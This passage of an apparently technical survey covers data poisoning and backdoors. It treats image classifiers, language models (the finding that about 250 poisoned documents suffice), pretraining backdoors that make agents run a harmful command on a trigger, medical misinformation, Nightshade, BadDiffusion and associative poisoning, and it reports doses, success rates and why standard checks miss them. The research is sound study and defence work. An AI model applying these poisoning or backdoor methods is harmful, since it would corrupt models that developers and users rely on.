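Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognise. They used PGD to alter each picture so that a separate network would misclassify it, then added the trigger and kept the correct label "bird". The L2 limit allowed each value to change by about five brightness steps on average, and every picture they inspected still matched its label. With 75 altered pictures, the attack now succeeded more than 50% of the time for half the labels. Ordinary accuracy did not visibly change. When they removed the trigger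 from the poisoned pictures, the network's loss on them was high, which confirms that it had relied on the trigger.

In that test the trigger was a black-and-white pattern in one corner. A fainter version needed about 300 pictures, or 0.6% of the training data. An attacker can use the faint trigger during training and a fully visible one later. This raised the success rate to nearly 100% wherever the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time. Random cropping and flipping made a trigger in one corner almost useless, but copying it into all four corners solved the problem.

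### Results under common conditions

The success rates above come from experiments that the attacks' designers set up. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced four attacks under roughly their original conditions, with success rates between 69% and 92%, and then changed the conditions. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% when the victim's training followed more common practice, including random flips and crops. It fell to 7% when the target was a mirror image of the picture that the attacker had planned for. This sensitivity is a serious weakness, because an attacker who wants a real car to go unrecognised can't know exactly how it will look to the camera.

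Some pictures in the original experiments were so distorted that they barely counted as clean-label, including one of an unrecognisable cat. The share of data altered was also an incomplete measure of the attacker's effort. When the team kept the share at 1% but changed the size of the training set, success rates changed with no consistent trend.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then set up a benchmark with random targets and a limit of 8/255 on each change. For fine-tuning, the victim retrains a final layer on 2,500 pictures, 25 of them poisoned. Training from scratch uses either all 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 500 of them poisoned, or 100,000 pictures, 250 of them poisoned, from TinyImageNet, which has 200 labels. The table gives the success rates. Bullseye Polytope is a variant of feature collision that surrounds the target's features with those of several poisons.

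| Attack | Fine-tuning, known network | Fine-tuning, unseen network | From scratch, CIFAR-10 | From scratch, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26% | 32% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 0% |

No attack does well in every column. Bullseye Polytope is a serious threat when fine-tuning keeps the features fixed and the attacker knows them, but it nearly always fails if the victim uses a different network. The backdoor attack was designed for larger changes to the pictures, which it needs to make the pictures hard to recognise.

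Gradient matching's 26% success rate is an average over three network designs. When Geiping and colleagues ran the same benchmark, they succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18, the design they had built the poisons on, but only 8% of the time against VGG-11. Building the poisons on all three designs raised the VGG-11 figure to 35%. Their earlier 90% success rate against ResNet-18 came from a test that allowed changes twice as large.

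### Some pictures are much harder to poison

Even under fixed conditions, an average can hide large differences between targets. In the snout example, it took four added cats to move the boundary past a dog with a snout length of 5.5. Moving it past a dog with a snout length of 7 would take eleven added cats with the maximum length of 10, and the classifier would then mislabel three of the ten original dogs.

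Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how much the success of gradient matching varies from one attack to another. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures of airplanes and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes, which made 900 attacks. For each attack, they poisoned 1% of the training data and trained eight ResNet-18 networks on it. The average success rate was 78.9%, but 58.7% of the attacks worked on all eight networks, while 17.4% worked less than 40% of the time.

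They suspected that pictures which are easy to classify are hard to poison. To test this, they trained 100 networks on clean data for 40 passes each and recorded the share of all passes, across all networks, in which each test picture got its correct label. They call this share ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). They then attacked the 50 pictures with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each of the ten classes, again with nine wrong labels and eight networks, making 72,000 attacks in total. For airplanes, the success rate was 47.3% on the high-EPA pictures and 93.8% on the low-EPA ones.

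Part of that gap may not come from poisoning. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of picture and wrong label, a clean network already gave the attacker's label. Xu and colleagues removed these from a later analysis but don't mention removing them here, and most of them presumably involve low-EPA pictures. Their fine-tuning experiment avoids the problem, because it used only pictures that every clean network finally classified correctly:

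| Attack, with fine-tuning | High-EPA pictures | Low-EPA pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

The differences remain large, so some correctly classified pictures are much easier to poison than others. Poisoning more of the training data doesn't fully make up for a difficult target. On ten high-EPA pictures, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% increased the success rate of gradient matching only from 63.8% to 72.5%. On ten low-EPA pictures, poisoning 0.1% was enough for a success rate of 70%.

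The attacker's choice of label matters as well. For ships, the average success rate ranged from 67% for the hardest wrong label to 93% for the easiest. EPA can't predict this, because it is the same for every wrong label. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how large a single gradient step a clean network needs before it gives the target the attacker's label:

δ = min{η > 0 : the network with parameters θ − η · gₜ gives the target the attacker's label}

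A smaller δ should mean an easier attack. In eight of the ten classes, δ was smaller on average for the easiest wrong label than for the hardest, but for horses it was clearly larger.

EPA is better at separating extreme cases than at ranking ordinary ones. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with attack success rate was only −0.14 for gradient matching, but −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope. EPA did not work on TinyImageNet. For one wrong label, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of attempts against high-EPA pictures and 25% against low-EPA ones, although low-EPA pictures were expected to be easier to attack. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training pictures per label, which makes the networks' predictions unstable.

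They suggest that owners use EPA to find their most vulnerable pictures and give those extra protection. But owners can calculate EPA only for pictures they have, and an attacker may choose a target the owner has never seen. They also assume that the attacker knows the clean training data, the network design and the training method. The 47% success rate on the hardest airplanes is lower than the averages suggested, but it doesn't show how often a less informed attacker would succeed.

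## Poisoning the training data of a generative model

In many of the classifier experiments, the attacker poisoned 1% of the training data. Developers train large generators on so much data that an attacker could hardly supply that share. A language model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 1% of that is 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million documents of 1,700 tokens each. How practical poisoning is therefore depends on whether the attacker needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents.

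An attacker doesn't need false labels to poison a language model, since a document in which nonsense follows a trigger teaches the model to write nonsense after that trigger. If x is an ordinary prompt, τ the trigger and y the output the attacker wants, the goal of a backdoor is to raise the average of

log p(y | x, τ)

while leaving the model's answers to prompts without τ as they were.

### 250 documents

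In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount of text. They tested each of these eight setups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, placed at random points in training, and ran every combination three times.

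The attack was meant to make a model print gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To measure this, the team used perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text of n tokens is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 10 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Coherent prose scores low because the earlier words make the next one easier to predict, while random tokens score high. Souly and colleagues had every model continue 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the two sets of text. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase at which the text was noticeably worse.

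With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% of that for the largest. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same number of poisoned documents had about the same effect on both, at about the same stage of training. The team tried only three doses, so the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 250 documents and could rise a little with model size.

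### Why the number matters more than the share

A likely explanation is that clean text contains no evidence about the trigger. If k poisoned documents enter a corpus of N clean ones, their share of the corpus is k/(k + N), which shrinks as N grows. But if the trigger appears nowhere else, the poisoned documents make up all the text that contains it, however large N is. The model therefore can't learn a different continuation for the trigger from more clean text, though the extra training can still weaken the backdoor because it changes the same parameters.

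Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution in their main experiment. To separate the two effects, they held the model's size fixed. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, yet the attack's success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another test, they started from three points in Pythia's original training, and by the latest point the model had seen four times as much clean text as by the earliest. It learned the backdoor about equally quickly from each.

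The pattern also held for fine-tuning. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed. For a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at every dataset size. The team fitted a formula to those runs, with n examples in total and k of them poisoned:

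success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

Under this formula, increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate. The formula matches the trend better than the actual numbers. It predicts an 80% success rate with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the number needed in the runs.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on how the model is trained. When each batch contained more poisoned examples, the attack needed more of them in total, perhaps because the model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, had a larger effect. Raising it sixteenfold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo from 90 to 20.

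### What later clean training does

A model normally goes through much more training after training on a poisoned document, and Souly and colleagues found that this can weaken a backdoor. When they continued training Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, though they had too few cases to say why. In one run with only five poisoned batches, the decline was roughly logarithmic, with the success rate falling by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in clean steps. In Llama, when all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

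Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked faster. The team fine-tuned the language-switching models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 examples nearly eliminated it in Pythia. This training relied on knowing which behaviour to correct, so a developer unaware of the backdoor might never train against it.

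Souly and colleagues didn't put their 72 models through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and they say earlier evidence is inconclusive on whether backdoors survive it. In one earlier experiment, backdoors that made models produce gibberish survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but backdoors that made them answer harmful requests mostly did not. In another, backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but the researchers had planted them by fine-tuning a finished model.

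### Backdoors that make an agent act

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives the rest of training. They poisoned only the text used for pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from the web. They then trained each model on clean data to be an agent that carries out requests by writing commands for a computer to run. This training had three stages: imitating example answers, learning which of two answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. They counted the attack as successful if the agent wrote a particular harmful command when the trigger appeared.

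The models had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other, an everyday trigger, was a kind of file path that users at a certain company might type themselves. The agent had 32 tries at each of about 1,000 test prompts per trigger. The table gives the share of prompts on which the attack succeeded at least once, with the range across three training runs in brackets, and the average success rate of a single try.

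| Parameters | Everyday trigger, 32 tries | Everyday trigger, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues favour the 32-try figure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The one-try figure is the relevant one for a user who makes a single request. The gap between the two figures also shows how much the backdoor's success varies by prompt. In one of the 4-billion-parameter runs with the rare string, a single try succeeded 4.0% of the time. If all prompts were equally susceptible, at least one of 32 tries would have succeeded on 1 − 0.96³², or about 73%, of them. The actual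 figure was 20.0%, so the backdoor worked fairly often on some prompts and almost never on the others.

Clean training did little to remove the everyday backdoor from the largest model. The backdoor's 32-try success rate was 92.0% after the first clean stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Before these stages it averaged 30.2%, because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size), so ordinary ability tests would not have exposed the attack.

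The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which an agent obeys the trigger, while others stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose. With the everyday trigger and the largest model, the attack succeeded on 3.2% of prompts using imitated conversations and 92.7% using stated facts. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a learned response but not a learned belief, because they never contradict the belief. This resembles the explanation for why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

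The table doesn't give a clean comparison of the triggers, because Hu and colleagues tested them with different requests. They put the everyday trigger in requests to set up software, and the rare string in file and disk tasks, where the planted command would be a less natural response. Models without poison never wrote the command, and poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of tries on the file and disk tasks without the rare string. But the team doesn't describe testing poisoned models on the same setup requests with a neutral file path in place of the trigger. Some of the 92.7% may therefore be due to the kind of request rather than the trigger.

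### Comparing the doses

At a poison rate of 0.1%, a training set of 100 billion tokens contains 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 that were enough in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses, with one training run for each. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five combinations of model size and trigger that they tested.

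Even this comparison is inexact, because their documents were much shorter. Their reported poison rates work out to about 200 tokens per document, compared with an average of 1,680 in the work by Souly and colleagues, so their 250 documents contained only about 50,000 tokens. The closest match in total tokens is their run with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. In the largest model from that run, the rare string succeeded on 1.4% of prompts within 32 tries, and on 0.07% of single tries. A dose that reliably produces gibberish straight after pretraining therefore had almost no effect on the finished agent's behavior.

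The single runs are too noisy to show how success depends on the amount of poison. In the largest model, 50,000 poisoned documents did slightly worse (0.8%) than 2,500. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 20.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of 40 billion tokens. That is more than double the best result for a model of that size trained on 100 billion tokens with about ten times as much poison. The difference could be chance, or it could mean that the amount of clean text matters after all for this kind of backdoor. The main experiment can't show which, because every model in it received the same poison and the same amount of text.

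### Beyond 13 billion parameters

Hu and colleagues describe the leading models as orders of magnitude larger than their own, and neither team has results for models that large. If the required number of documents stays constant, poisoning gets easier as developers collect more text, because the attacker has more places to put the same few hundred documents. The rising success rates in the table also suggest that larger models are easier to poison, since only model size changed from row to row. But the table covers a narrow range of sizes, and the results for the two smaller models overlap.

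The trend may not hold for attacks on fine-tuning. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several of these attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with model size. Some attacks that directly edit a model's parameters were less effective on recent models than on earlier ones.

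Many leading developers also now add a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues don't know whether a backdoor would survive it. Their attack plants one fixed command. They haven't shown that poisoned text can teach an agent to adapt a harmful command to the computer it runs on, or to hide a different weakness in each program it writes. Souly and colleagues leave open whether teaching a model more complex behaviour requires more poisoned text.

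### False statements without a trigger

Poisoning can also change a model's output for all users. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) put medical misinformation into the training text of language models. According to figures quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines, using 2,000 articles they generated for five US dollars. Harmful content in the models' output rose by 4.8%.

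That is a much weaker effect than a trigger produces, although the attackers used more than twice as many tokens as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment contained. Ordinary text about vaccines probably weakened the effect, because it contradicts the false articles. The amount of such text varies widely by topic. In their supplement, Alber and colleagues count medical terms in The Pile, a large open text collection. Words related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most common, while the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. An attacker might therefore have a larger effect with the same number of articles about an obscure drug.

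A small effect can still matter if many patients use the model, and the usual tests would miss it. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks. Alber and colleagues instead checked the models' statements against a database of known medical relationships. This check caught 91.9% of the harmful output, although about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless.

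### Changing what a word means to an image generator

Nightshade, the tool whose altered pictures LightShed learned to detect, attacks a concept such as "dog" in a text-to-image model. A model trained on the poisoned pictures may draw a cat when asked for a dog. Shan, Ding and colleagues (*Nightshade*, 2023) intended the tool for artists who want to deter companies from training on their work without permission. An artist only has to publish the altered pictures with captions where a company might collect them, and needs no access to the training.

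The attack works because most concepts appear in only a small share of the training data. Shan and colleagues examined a collection of 600 million captioned pictures and found that more than 92% of concepts appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions. To change what the model draws for "dog", the attacker has to outweigh only the pictures of dogs and closely related things.

The simplest method is to add pictures with the wrong captions, such as pictures of cats captioned as dogs. In one model trained from scratch on one million pictures, each concept had about 2,260 related clean pictures on average. Adding 500 mislabeled pictures for a concept made the model draw the wrong thing 77% of the time, according to an automatic classifier. But anyone who compares the pictures with their captions can spot the mistake.

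Nightshade therefore keeps the caption correct and alters a real photograph of a dog, x, until its features resemble those of a generated picture of a cat, c. It adjusts the change δ to minimise

‖F(x + δ) − F(c)‖² + α · max(‖δ‖ − p, 0)

F computes the picture's features, and the second term penalises any visible change above a limit p. ‖δ‖ measures the change in a way designed to match what people notice, rather than with the L2 or L-infinity norm. The method applies the feature-collision idea from attacks on classifiers to many pictures at once. Clean photographs of dogs differ in pose, breed and background, so their effects on the model partly cancel. The altered photographs all push the model towards a typical cat, so each one has more effect.

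The attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with 50 altered pictures and more than 84% of the time with 200. Any picture that the classifier assigned to a different concept counted as a success, but this also happened up to 8% of the time with clean models. The attack also worked when the attacker and the developer used different models, with success rates of 72% to 90% for 200 altered pictures.

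These small numbers partly reflect the way Shan and colleagues tested large models such as Stable Diffusion XL. They updated already trained models with 100,000 new pictures instead of training them from scratch. Ten words common in prompts each appeared in 0.07% of captions on average. An update of that size would therefore contain only about 70 clean pictures for a typical word, fewer than the altered ones if an attacker added 100.

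When the team trained models from scratch, the number of altered pictures needed to poison a concept rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to it, at about 2% of them. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for triggers, probably because a rare trigger, unlike "dog", has no clean examples to compete with. If the 2% rule held for the whole collection of 600 million pictures, about 0.1% of which have captions that mention dogs, an attacker would need roughly 12,000 altered pictures to poison that concept. The team didn't test the rule at that scale.

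Poisoning one concept also affects its neighbours. With 100 altered pictures, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on the chosen concept, 76% on its closest relatives and 5% on distant ones, which is no more than a clean model's error rate. So a user can't avoid the problem by asking for a "puppy" instead of a "dog". When the team poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pictures each, the model became worse at drawing everything. Its FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6, not far from the 49.4 of a model that outputs random noise, but the training data contained one poisoned picture for every four clean ones.

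A version of Stable Diffusion poisoned with 500 images still failed 84% of the time after further training on 200,000 clean ones. If a concept appears in 0.07% of captions, only about 140 of those clean images would have captions that mention it, so the model had few examples from which to relearn it.

### Backdoors that need control of training

In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) describe BadDiffusion, an attack that builds a trigger into a diffusion model. They assume that the attacker trains the model, or fine-tunes someone else's, and then offers it for download. Publishing poisoned pictures isn't enough, because the attack also changes the noise process and the loss.

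In ordinary training, a picture x fades into noise n as √a · x + √(1 − a) · n, the same mixture as in purification, with a falling from 1 to 0. For poisoned examples, the attacker replaces this mixture with

xₜ = √a · y + (1 − √a) · r + √(1 − a) · n

where y is the picture that the attacker wants the model to produce and r is a training picture with the trigger on it. At a = 1 the result is y, and at a = 0 it is r plus noise. The network learns to reverse this path, so if the starting noise contains the trigger, the model gradually turns it into y. If the starting noise is ordinary, the model generates a normal picture.

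For small CIFAR-10 pictures, poisoning 5% of the training data was enough to add the backdoor in most of the team's tests. Poisoning 20% made a larger, face-generating model produce a particular picture of a cat whenever the starting noise contained the outline of a pair of glasses. These rates are high compared with the language-model experiments, but an attacker who runs the training can choose any rate. In some cases, ten passes through the data were enough to add the backdoor to an existing model.

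Someone who downloads the model would probably check the quality of its pictures, and a backdoored model can pass that check. Even with half the training data poisoned, the face generator's ordinary pictures had an FID about 10% better than the original model's. The additional training alone may explain the improvement, since the team didn't compare the backdoored model with a clean model that had received the same extra training.

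Chou and colleagues found by accident that limiting pixel values to their normal range at every denoising step disabled the backdoor without harming ordinary pictures. They warn that an attacker who expected this defence might get around it.

Other backdoors require different kinds of access. Chou and colleagues mention one that tampers only with the text encoder, the part of an image generator that turns a written request into numbers. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoors in diffusion models, includes EvilEdit, which edits the parameters of a finished model. It also includes an attack that only gives some training pictures the wrong caption and leaves the diffusion process unchanged. That attack could reach a developer who trains a model in-house on pictures from the web, whereas BadDiffusion threatens people who download a model someone else trained.

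## How altered training data changes what a generator produces

An attacker can change what a generator produces for every user by altering the patterns in its training data, without a trigger or any control over training. Training does not check the data against the world. If someone alters a collection of photographs so that most of the black cats wear red collars, a generator trained on it learns this pattern the same way it learns that cats have whiskers.

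### Why generators copy planted patterns

Many generators, including language models, learn by maximum likelihood, which means that training adjusts the model q to give the training examples as high a probability as possible. The average loss has two parts:

E[−log q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the distribution of the training data and q is the model's distribution. The entropy, H(p), measures how unpredictable the data are and doesn't depend on the model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q), measures how far q is from p, and is zero only if the two are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the generator reproduces p exactly, including anything an attacker has added, even if p differs from the true distribution of cats.

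Suppose half of all black cats wear red collars, but 70% of those in the altered training data do. On that data, a model that assigns a red collar its true probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69 for this feature, while a model that assigns it 70% has a loss of 0.61. Because training reduces the loss, it moves the model toward 70% and away from the true rate.

Diffusion models reach the same result in a different way. They are trained to minimise the squared error of the network's noise estimate, and the estimate with the smallest average error is the average of all the possible answers. Estimating the noise in a picture is equivalent to estimating the clean picture underneath, so the ideal network in effect outputs a weighted average of the training pictures that could have produced the noisy one. At some point during sampling, a black cat may be recognisable while its neck is still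 hidden by noise. If 70% of the matching training pictures have a red collar, the estimate at the neck is mostly red, and about 70% of the finished cats will wear one. In a GAN, the discriminator uses the same altered pictures as its examples of real ones.

In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed that a diffusion model readily picks up a repeated object. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on pictures that all contained the same toy, in different places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. When they prompted the model for scenes such as a campfire, the toy appeared in every result. They then built software that blends a company's logo into other people's pictures and leaves the captions unchanged. Models trained on those pictures added the logo even when the prompt didn't mention it. However, the attack makes logos more common, so anyone who counts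 them in the output can notice it.

### Changing a relation while every count stays the same

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack that changes how often two features occur together without changing how often each occurs. Counting each feature separately therefore can't reveal the attack.

Take two features that are either absent (0) or present (1), and let a, b, c and d be the shares of records with the combinations (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The attacker adds ε to two of the shares and subtracts it from the others:

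a + ε, b − ε, c − ε, d + ε

Here ε is a share of the records, not a perturbation budget. The share of records without the first feature was a + b and is now (a + ε) + (b − ε), which still equals a + b. The other three marginal shares are also unchanged because the ε terms cancel.

The relation between the features does change. Mohus and colleagues measure it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for unrelated features. If u and v are the shares of records without the first and the second feature, the coefficient is

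(ad − bc) / √(u(1 − u)v(1 − v))

The denominator contains only marginal shares, so it stays fixed. The numerator becomes (a + ε)(d + ε) − (b − ε)(c − ε), which equals ad − bc + ε because the four shares add up to 1. If the features were unrelated, ad − bc was zero, and the new correlation is

ε / √(u(1 − u)v(1 − v))

For example, suppose a dataset has 10,000 photographs of cats. Half the cats are black, and half of the black cats and half of the others wear red collars. The attacker chooses ε = 0.1 and replaces 2,000 photographs, swapping 1,000 of black cats without collars for ones of black cats with collars, and 1,000 of other cats with collars for ones of other cats without collars.

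| | No red collar | Red collar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other cats | 2,500 → 3,500 | 2,500 → 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Black cats | 2,500 → 1,500 | 2,500 → 3,500 | 5,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The collection still has 5,000 black cats and 5,000 red collars, but 70% of the black cats now wear a red collar, compared with 30% of the other cats. This raises the correlation between being black and wearing a red collar from 0 to 0.1/0.25 = 0.4.

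The attacker needs to replace fewer records when the features are rare, because the denominator of the correlation is smaller. If each feature occurs in 10% of the records, reaching a correlation of 0.4 requires replacing 7.2% of them, and if each occurs in 1%, about 0.8%. The attack can also hide a real correlation, since setting ε = bc − ad brings it to zero.

### Experiments on faces and recipes

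Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on two image generators, a GAN and a diffusion model, using small versions of pictures from CelebA (celebrity faces) and Recipe1M (food). They replaced training pictures with others from the same collection that had the desired combination of features. For each setting they trained ten clean and ten poisoned models, then used classifiers to detect the features in the generated pictures. The table gives the average correlations.

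| Features | Generator | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth, lipstick | GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| Open mouth, lipstick | Diffusion | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones, male | GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Olive oil, eggs | GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| Vanilla, baking soda | GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

All six changes went in the intended direction and were statistically significant, although the one for olive oil and eggs was tiny. The diffusion model has no results for food because it failed to learn the recipe pictures properly even without an attack.

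The generators only partly reproduced the correlations between attributes. In the original face pictures, the correlation between high cheekbones and being male is about −0.24. The clean GAN reproduced a little over half of that and the clean diffusion model about a quarter. Some of the loss may come from the classifiers, since mislabeling pictures usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is.

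The attack worked less well on features that vary continuously. When the team tried to change the correlations between the average amounts of red, green and blue in a picture, only one of six attacks on the GAN had a significant effect. In the diffusion model, an attack meant to strengthen the correlation between green and blue weakened it.

### How much data the attacker must replace

Mohus and colleagues present the attack as practical because it requires access to only part of the training data, but that part can be large. In their own example, they calculate that an attacker would have to remove 70,170 of the 121,599 training pictures, or 58%, to link high cheekbones with being male as strongly as possible. Elsewhere they say that at most 20% of the whole collection can be replaced, because the replacements come from a held-out fifth of it. They don't state how many pictures they replaced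 to get the results in the table.

The face results probably come from an attack near the maximum size. The held-out fifth contains about 40,500 pictures, of which roughly 5,300 show men with high cheekbones. If no picture is used twice, ε can't exceed 5,300/121,599, or about 0.043. By the formula, that would raise the correlation in the training data from −0.24 to only −0.06, while replacing 58% would raise it to 0.94. The poisoned GAN's pictures had a correlation of 0.44, which is close to what the larger attack would produce if the GAN copied about half of the correlation in its training data. An attack that large would mean using some replacement pictures six or seven times, or drawing on a larger pool than the one described.

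A separate experiment tested attackers with less control. The attacker controlled a share ε of the face pictures, from 0% to 30% in steps of 5%, and tried to link open mouths with lipstick in the GAN. The effect was significant from 10% upwards but not at 5%, where ten models per step were too few to distinguish it from chance. The correlation in the training data rises in proportion to ε from the start, so 10% is not a threshold below which the attack fails.

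Even so, 10% of this training set is about 12,000 pictures. Lipstick and open mouths appear in tens of thousands of clean photographs, all of which weaken the planted link. The attacker therefore needs a share of the data, as with Nightshade, rather than a fixed number of examples, as with a rare trigger. The attack is hard on a collection of several hundred million web pictures, but much easier on a fine-tuning set or a table of hospital data, where 10% may be a few hundred records.

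### Synthetic tables

Other researchers have shown that table generators, which Mohus and colleagues didn't test, also copy planted relations. In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) gave four open language models 80 example rows and had each model write 5,000 new ones. The altered rows were in the prompt, not the training data, so the experiment tests copying from examples rather than poisoning in the strict sense.

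When an attacker linked race to the outcome in 30% of the example rows in a table about reoffending, the difference between racial groups in the synthetic tables grew from 0.13–0.51 to 0.25–0.72, depending on the model. The rest of the table can stay much the same. With 60% of the rows altered in a table of census incomes, one model's error in the relation the attacker targeted rose from 0.081 to 0.233, while the average error among the other columns rose only from 0.108 to 0.116.

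Unlike associative poisoning, this attack also shifted some individual columns. In the table about reoffending, the numerical columns generated by all four models moved further from the real data. But people use this method of generating data when they have very few real rows, and a user with only 80 may have too few for a reliable comparison.

The recipient of a synthetic table often has no real rows to compare it with, which prevents an audit, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data*. They flipped the labels of 10%, 30% or 50% of the records in three real tables before training three kinds of generator on them. Flipping 10% made one measure of the distance between the synthetic and the real data almost five times as large. A recipient without the original table could miss even this crude damage, which anyone holding the table would see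 immediately.

### What quality scores leave out

The usual score for generated pictures, FID, passes each picture through a network called Inception, which turns it into 2,048 numbers. FID then compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of these numbers in two collections:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

*MIND* (2026) notes that two distributions can have the same average and covariance and still be very different. *Normalizing Flow-Based Metric for Image Generation* (2024) gives an example in which the distance between a single round cloud of points and a mixture of four separate clouds is zero.

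FID may detect a planted link between two features, because it uses covariance, which describes how numbers vary together. But the score adds up changes across all 2,048 numbers, so a change in one relation may hardly affect it. The numbers also reflect what Inception learned to recognise. According to *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026), they are closely tied to ImageNet's labels, which may have little to do with the features an attacker chooses. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, describes a case in which FID was used on synthetic chest X-rays with an added network made for X-rays, and warns against treating any value as an absolute measure of quality.

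A more basic problem is that developers normally compare generated pictures with the training set. If that set is poisoned, a generator that copies the poisoned data gets a good score, better than one that ignored it would get.

Mohus and colleagues measured FID in this way and describe the scores of clean and poisoned models as nearly identical. In their significance tests, however, the poisoned GANs scored significantly worse on both pairs of facial features and significantly better on vanilla and baking soda, while the other three comparisons showed no clear difference. Without a clean model for comparison, a developer would have little reason to find any of these scores suspicious.

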